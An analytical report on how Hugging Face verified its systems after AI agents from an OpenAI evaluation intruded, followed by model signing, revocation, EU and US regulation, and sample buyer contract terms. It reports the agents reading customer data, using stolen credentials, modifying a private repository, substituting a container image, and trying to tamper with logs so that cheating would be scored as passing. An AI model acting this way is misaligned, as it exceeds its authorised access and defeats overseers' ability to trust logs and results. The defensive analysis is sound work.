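| What the agents reached | What they did or could have done | What Hugging Face checked | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer datasets | Read five | The agents' recovered actions and its own logs | Access that neither recorded |
| An internal database | Read it | Network traffic, and writes from the machines it examined | Small extractions, and writes from other machines |
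| Source code | Had permission to write, and modified one private repository | Code changes and automated workflows | Changes that left no trace in the code's history |
| Published software | Could have tried to alter it through the source code | Hashes of the published files | A change to both a file and its expected hash |
| Public models | Could have uploaded files with users' credentials | Recovered actions and logs | Uploads that looked like the owner's own |

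The finding about published software is the strongest. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the packages and container images (ready-to-run bundles of software) matched their expected hashes. If the agents couldn't change those hashes, the match rules out any alteration of the files, even one that no log recorded.

noze also reports that the review found no unauthorised code changes or branches, but this is too broad. OpenAI later said that the agents had modified a private repository and submitted the change as a draft. The draft was closed without anyone merging it, and nothing from it reached a release. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* is more precise, stating that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change that shipped.

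The evidence about public models is weaker. On 16 July, Hugging Face said its software was "verified clean", but for models it reported only "no evidence of tampering". Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a summary of Hugging Face's later timeline, and this summary states more firmly that no other customer-facing models were affected. However, it describes a reconstruction from the actions that Hugging Face could recover, and mentions no comparison of model files with hashes from before the attack.

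The 14 user credentials make such a comparison more important. If an agent had used one to replace a model, the hub's records might have shown an ordinary upload by the owner. To rule this out, Hugging Face would have to ask the owners or trace each upload to the machine that sent it. There is no sign that the agents altered anyone's model, and they had little reason to, since they wanted test answers. But users had to rely on Hugging Face's assurance that no models had been altered.

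### Two meanings of a clean result

"No evidence of tampering" can mean that investigators made a thorough check and found nothing, or that nobody checked. "Evidence of no tampering" requires a check that would probably have detected a change. Suppose the probability of tampering before the check is *q*, and the check would detect tampering with probability *d*. If the check finds nothing, the probability falls to

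*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*)

If *q* is 10%, the result depends heavily on *d*:

| Check | *d* | Probability of tampering after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% |
| A log review that would catch half of all changes | 50% | 5.3% |
| A hash comparison with a reliable record | 99.9% | About 0.01% |

*d* can be low for a log review. noze reports that a simple search of the logs recovered only 25% of the secrets the agents had taken. The rest were in the logs too, but they were encoded, and investigators had to decode them first.

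Outsiders saw even less of the campaign. The security company HiddenLayer retrieved 510 of 544 items from two public repositories where the agents had stored files. These items covered less than nine of the campaign's roughly 108 hours. HiddenLayer warns in *Dead Drops in Public* (2026) that an event missing from this material may still have happened.

Intruders may also alter the logs. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that agents in the OpenAI evaluation tried to tamper with logs to help get its scoring program to accept cheating. Logs that an intruder could have edited can't show on their own that nothing changed.

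The incident included one confirmed substitution, inside OpenAI. An agent caused a software cache to store a different container image under a trusted name. A program that requested the image by name could have received the substitute, but one that also checked the image's hash would have rejected it. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job had used the substitute.

### How users could have confirmed the finding

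Suppose Harbor signed a model release on 1 June, and a clinic downloaded it from Hugging Face on 12 July, while the agents were inside. After reading the disclosure, the clinic could check its copy against Harbor's signature without relying on Hugging Face's logs. If the release were unsigned, the clinic could still compare its files with a copy that someone had downloaded in June.

The signature has to come from Harbor itself. The agents had users' upload credentials, so a hub that signs every upload, as in the Kaggle prototype, would sign the agents' uploads too.

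A hub could protect unsigned models by publishing a daily list of the hashes of all its public files and recording the list's hash in an outside transparency log. After the breach, anyone could have compared the list for 8 July with the one for 14 July. Files with the same hash on both days would be unchanged, and the hub could ask owners to confirm changes to the rest. The comparison would miss a file that someone replaced for an hour and then restored, so people who downloaded a model during the breach would still need to check their own copies.

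Someone independent of the hub should run the log. NVIDIA would not be a good choice to run Hugging Face's log, because it has bought Hugging Face (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*).

### Revoking a signature

Revoking a key, certificate or signature means announcing that users should no longer rely on it. If someone steals Harbor's private key, Harbor has to revoke the key and sign its genuine releases again with a new one. If the key is safe but one release contains a backdoor, revoking the key would needlessly invalidate the good releases too. Harbor should instead add the bad release's manifest hash to a signed list of withdrawn releases and publish a corrected replacement.

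With Sigstore, a list like this is also the practical way to withdraw a single release, because the short-lived certificate will already have expired.

Revocation protects only users whose software keeps checking for it. Suppose 1,000 servers run the withdrawn model. Of these, 600 check every day, 300 check once a week on evenly spread days, and 100 never check. After one day, about 357 servers are still running the model. After a week, only the 100 that never check are still running it, and that number doesn't fall any further.

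Harbor could reach more of them by making its approval expire. Each week it would sign a short statement that the release is still good, and the software would refuse to load the model without a recent one. The Weight Custody Manifest's requirement for regular renewal is similar. But if Harbor forgot to sign a statement or went out of business, every server that enforced the rule would stop. A hospital might reasonably prefer a longer expiry period, even though a revocation would then take longer to reach it.

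### Copies that a withdrawal leaves behind

There seems to be no well-documented case of a hub withdrawing a genuine model because an outsider had altered it. The closest examples are models that their own publishers made harmful, such as the five that Hugging Face disabled in November 2026. Disabling their pages didn't delete the copies from 2,807 downloads or the copy on Ollama.

Nobody knows how many copies remain on private machines, since people may have deleted some and passed others on. In *Hugging Face sperrt fünf KI-Modelle mit versteckten Befehlen für Schadsoftware*, Dobler (2026) told readers to check which models were on their computers.

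One hash per model would not have been enough for that check. The two "uncensored" models changed on 26 November, and ThreatRoundup notes that earlier copies also contain the hidden program. If a warning listed only the later version's hash, a user with an earlier copy would find no match and might wrongly conclude that the copy was safe.

Derived models are harder to find because they often lose the original name. If a volunteer compresses an altered copy of Harbor's model and publishes it as "clinic-helper-4bit", a search for Harbor's name or the bad file's hash will miss it. Removing one model also leaves similar ones in place. Stokel-Walker reports that Hugging Face removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but that in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models with tags indicating removed safety restrictions.

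A company can overlook a copy of a model even when it controls every copy. OpenAI withdrew the family of internal research models responsible for most of the July attack. By 23 July it had reported that all work with them was shut down and their weights were locked. It stopped using derivative models on 25 July, and on 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint from the family. OpenAI had never released these models, so it only had to search its own systems.

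A publisher of open weights doesn't know who has its model, so before any incident it needs to set up a way to warn users. A commenter on Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether there was a notification feed for future incidents. Download tools could improve on a feed by checking the publisher's list of withdrawn hashes each time they load a model. If they also checked the hash of the model it was recorded as derived from, the warning would reach people running a compressed copy that a volunteer published under another name.

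## Writing the requirement into law and contracts

Harbor can sign its releases, keep training records and publish a list of withdrawn models, but in most cases the law doesn't require it to. The US medicine rule required comparable precautions, and its parts can serve as a checklist for a rule about models.

| Question | The medicine rule | A possible rule for models |
|---|---|---|
| Who is responsible? | Each manufacturer and packer | Whoever publishes a set of files |
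| Which products does it cover? | Most nonprescription medicines that the public can reach while they are on sale | Models above a set level of use or risk |
| What is an adequate feature? | One that is hard to copy or carries an identifying mark | A signature over every file that affects the output |
| What must users learn? | Which feature to look for | Whose signature to expect, and what it doesn't show |
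| Who is exempt? | Listed products, and companies whose petitions the FDA grants | Research copies and private experiments, for example |
| What follows from a breach? | The product is adulterated or misbranded, even if its contents are sound | The release is defective, even if its weights are genuine |

Because the Code of Federal Regulations uses the word "packer", a company that packs another firm's pills has to seal its own packs. By the same logic, a volunteer who compresses Harbor's model would have to sign the compressed copy, and Harbor would not be responsible for it.

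Exemptions can also be partial. Most aerosol medicines need tamper-evident packaging but don't need a label describing it, presumably because people can't easily open an aerosol can and close it again. A rule for models could excuse a closed online service from publishing signatures for weights that nobody downloads, but still require it to show which model is running.

No current law settles all six questions for model files. Some laws require integrity, meaning the developer must protect the model. Others require only disclosure, such as a mark showing that AI made a picture. Very few require evidence of integrity that a user can check.

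### High-risk systems in the EU

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to a general rule against tampering, but it covers only "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or prioritise emergency patients. A model that only drafts a clinic's letters would probably not be covered.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and to model poisoning, which means manipulating a pre-trained component used in training.

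This is a requirement for integrity. A developer could use signatures or other methods to help meet it, and need not give customers a signature to check. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" also doesn't cover a publisher who deliberately puts a backdoor in its own model. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies further legal difficulties in Article 15 and in the Act's security provisions for general-purpose models.

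*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the application of Article 15 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will be exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private hospital could therefore keep using an older system that never has to meet Article 15.

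The regulation gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. CEN-CENELEC's draft cybersecurity standard, *prEN 18282*, covers the same attacks as Article 15. The finished standard could name methods that are too easy to defeat, as the FDA's enforcement guide did for medicines. For example, it might rule out a hash posted on the same page as the model.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers software and connected devices sold in the EU. Products must protect programs, data and settings against unauthorised changes and report any corruption. The duty to report corruption comes closer to tamper-evidence than anything in Article 15. As adopted, the Act requires manufacturers to report serious incidents from September 2026 and applies in full from 11 December 2027. It clearly covers a commercial program that contains a model, but it is less clear whether a weight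 file alone counts as software.

Under the European Union regulation, a high-risk system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements also counts as meeting those in Article 15, as far as the manufacturer's declaration covers them.

### The most capable general-purpose models

Developers of the most capable models have separate security duties under the AI Act. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can follow a voluntary code or show in another way that they comply. The code's drafters expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

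The code's safety and security chapter, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, mostly covers assessing and reducing large-scale risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks or people losing control of a model. Its security measures focus on theft and unauthorised access. Companies that sign the code agree to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, control who can access those weights, and check training data for signs of tampering. They may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same aim.

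These security commitments end when the developer makes the weights public. That makes sense for preventing theft, because nobody needs to steal a file that anyone can download. But public release is also when a hospital or hobbyist first has to worry about receiving an altered copy, and the chapter doesn't require a signature that would help them detect one.

The developer must describe its security in a report to the EU's AI Office. The regulator therefore receives some evidence of integrity, but a person who downloads the model may receive none.

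### Marks on AI content

The rules on outputs are further along. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies to mark AI-generated audio, images, video and text in machine-readable form. It has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. Jarovsky (2026) reported in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* that the grace period for older systems ended on 2 December. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

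Article 50 requires disclosure, and the accompanying code of practice goes a little further. It requires companies to sign the information they attach to a file "in a secure and tamper-evident manner" (quoted in IPTC, 2026). They must also add an invisible watermark, avoid deliberately removing existing marks where feasible, and offer a free way to detect their own marks. By 2 February 2027, they must provide a way for people to find the right detector without trying each company's in turn.

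The code is voluntary, but companies have good reasons to sign it. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* says enforcement will focus on whether signatories follow it. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a company that doesn't sign will have to justify its own methods to the authorities.

By 18 November 2026, there were 266 signatories, 103 of whom had signed the section on marking outputs (European Commission, 2026). They included Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which publish popular open-weight models, were not on the list.

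Ball (2026) objects in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that a company can fully comply with Article 50 while a person who receives a marked picture learns nothing from it. The medicine rule avoids this by requiring a printed label. The code's free detectors should help, but a reader still has to suspect a picture before checking it. A separate part of the code covers visible labels on deepfakes and some published text.

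Signed records can also reveal sensitive information. The campaign group WITNESS (2026) complained that the second draft of the code left privacy out of its main measure on signed metadata. It also asked for stronger rules on open-weight models and on keeping the chain of provenance intact. The final text addresses the privacy complaint by encouraging companies to leave out sensitive information and to store separately any that they need.

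California's AI Transparency Act is narrower. It covers images, video and audio, but not text, from generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users. Companies must embed a hidden disclosure that includes their name, the system's name and version, and the time of creation. They must also provide a free detector. A 2025 amendment moved the start date to 2 August 2026.

The same amendment bars model hubs, from 1 January 2027, from knowingly offering a generative AI system that fails to add the required disclosures. This is a precedent for regulating hubs, but it covers only marks on outputs, so a hub could comply and still distribute altered weights.

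### Government buyers and official guidance

The US government can also set requirements as a customer. Its defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year directs the Department of Defense to develop security requirements for the AI it buys, covering risks such as data poisoning, tampering and theft. The act leaves the department to decide whether suppliers must provide signatures.

Civilian procurement has become less uniform. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew a rule that required agencies to collect statements from software suppliers about their secure development practices, though agencies may still ask for them. A supplier's general statement is weaker evidence than a signature on a particular file, but it identifies someone responsible if it is false.

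Official guidance is more specific than most of these laws. A 2024 guide from the US standards agency NIST recommends hashes or digital signatures for a model and its components. In 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommended signing datasets and recording their history in an append-only log.

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary and is intended as the basis for a global standard from the European standards body ETSI. It asks developers to publish hashes of the model components they share, though signatures would be stronger evidence.

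| Measure | Position in December 2026 | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Integrity |
| EU code for general-purpose models, security chapter | Voluntary, but the legal duties behind it apply | Integrity until release, with evidence for the regulator |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Applies in full from December 2027 | Integrity, and reports of corruption |
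| AI Act, Article 50 | Applies to new and older systems | Disclosure |
| EU code on marking | Voluntary | Disclosure, with evidence of integrity for signed metadata |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Start date of August 2026, with duties for hubs from January 2027 | Disclosure |
| US defence procurement | The department has to develop requirements | Integrity |
| NIST, CISA and ETSI guidance | Voluntary | Evidence of integrity |

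The measures that ask most clearly for signed models or published hashes are therefore the ones that nobody has to follow.

### Whether signing should be compulsory

Verma and Patel, in *Exploiting Trust in Open-Source AI*, want hubs to enforce signing and keep an unalterable log of every upload, change and deletion that the public can query. They also propose a standard record for each model, with hashes of its weights, the sources of its training data, its fine-tuning history and the results of tests for hidden triggers. They argue that when signing is voluntary, publishers rarely sign models, and some signatures leave out important files.

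Their article also promotes a Trend Micro security product, so they have a commercial interest in stricter rules. But one good argument for requiring signatures doesn't depend on their evidence. Users can treat a missing signature as a warning only if nearly all genuine releases have one. A publisher that signs voluntarily protects users who know to expect its signature, but doesn't give them a reason to suspect other publishers' unsigned models.

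Opponents can first object that signing would take too much work. At ten minutes for each of the 3.27 million repositories on Hugging Face, it would take 545,000 hours, or about 270 years of full-time work for one person. The FDA's 1998 rule, by contrast, required new sealing for only about 22 products. Hubs could automate most of the work by signing uploads themselves, as in the Kaggle prototype, but those signatures would be weaker than the publishers' own.

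A law could exempt models with few downloads. A threshold of 10,000 downloads would have covered the fake Privacy Filter and the most popular Qwen2 imitation, but only after thousands of people had downloaded them. It would have missed the five malicious models of November 2026, which had 2,807 downloads between them. A threshold would be a poor way to catch attackers, but it would be useful for getting the publishers of widely used models to sign their files, so that users could recognise the genuine ones.

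Compulsory signing could also drive out people who publish anonymously. Drug manufacturers already had to identify themselves to the FDA, while a model's publisher may be a volunteer known only by a username. The law could let such people sign every release with the same key instead of giving a legal name. The key would show that version 2 came from whoever published version 1, although it wouldn't help the police find a malicious publisher.

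Opponents also worry about giving hubs and certificate authorities too much power. If every model needs an approved signature, a company that controls approval can exclude competitors or charge high fees. Even neutral wording can favour one technology. The EU's marking code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC concludes that no other technology meets its description of signed metadata.

The medicine rule largely avoided this by describing what a seal must achieve and letting manufacturers choose the design. A law on signing could accept any format that meets published criteria, including signatures made with a publisher's own key. It could also let publishers appeal when a hub blocks a model.

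The last objection is that signatures create a false sense of security. The owner of the "uncensored" models of November 2026 could have signed them, and a green badge might have attracted more victims. The FDA faced a similar problem and prohibited labels that imply a medicine is tamper-proof. Hubs could likewise show who signed a model and how long they have used that key, and avoid words such as "safe".

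The history of medicine packaging partly supports both sides. The FDA could act within weeks in 1982 because suitable seals already existed and a limited number of identifiable companies sold medicines through shops. Signing tools for models also exist, but model hubs have far more publishers, and many users' software doesn't check signatures.

Manufacturers also sealed most of their hard capsules before the 1998 rule required it, but the FDA had already given them an incentive. Under the 1989 rule, a company that sealed its capsules needed one fewer feature on the package.

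Phasing in the requirement would suit models better than imposing it on everyone immediately. Governments could start with companies that supply models commercially and organisations whose open models are widely used. Hubs would have to support signing and show the results of checks, while hobbyists could continue to publish unsigned models. The Cyber Resilience Act already makes a similar distinction by largely exempting open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

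### Sample terms for a buyer

A buyer can demand evidence of integrity without waiting for a new law. Article 25 of the EU's AI Act will also require the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical help the provider needs. Under the EU regulation of July 2026, companies that breach this duty can be fined. Article 25 applies from the same postponed dates as Article 15.

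A clinic buying a model could start from these terms and have a lawyer adapt them:

1. **Signed files.** The Supplier shall deliver each release with a signed manifest. The manifest shall list the hash of every file that affects the model's output, including the weights, tokenizer, configuration, chat template and loading code.
2. **Identity.** Before the first delivery, the Supplier shall give the Buyer its public key or signing identity by a route separate from the download.
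3. **History.** The Supplier shall name the model from which it derived the release, list each later change and say who made it. The Supplier shall identify any entry that it has not confirmed.
4. **Testing.** The Supplier shall test the files it delivers on the type of hardware that the Buyer will use. It shall provide a signed report of the methods, the results and the kinds of hidden behaviour that the tests could miss.
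5. **Changes.** The Supplier shall give 14 days' notice before it changes a file or substitutes another model. For an urgent security fix, it may give notice at the time of the change.
6. **Hosted models.** If the Supplier runs the model, it shall provide attestation reports on request and allow the Buyer to test the service without warning.
7. **Incidents.** Within 24 hours of suspecting tampering, the Supplier shall send the Buyer the hashes and dates of the affected releases. It shall preserve the relevant files and logs for at least 12 months.
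8. **Withdrawal.** The Supplier shall maintain a signed list of withdrawn releases and replace any withdrawn release that the Buyer uses.
9. **Verification.** The Buyer shall verify each release before using it and report any failure within one working day.
10. **Rejection.** The Buyer may reject a release that fails verification, even if the model appears to work. The Buyer need not pay for it until the Supplier delivers one that passes.

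The time limits are examples. A hospital that can't tolerate an interruption might want longer notice of changes and a second verified model ready to run. The tenth term follows the medicine rule, which makes an unsealed bottle illegal whatever it contains. Without it, a supplier could argue that the clinic must prove the altered file caused harm.

The ninth term places a duty on the clinic, but it also helps settle disputes. If the clinic keeps the result of each check, it can show whether the files were altered before they arrived or later on its own servers.

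These terms bind only a supplier who agrees to them. Most open-source licences provide a model without any warranty, so a clinic that downloads a volunteer's copy usually has nobody to hold responsible. The clinic can instead pay a company to select, test and sign a copy. The company can accept most of these terms even if it didn't train the model, but it can report only what the developer has disclosed about the original training data.
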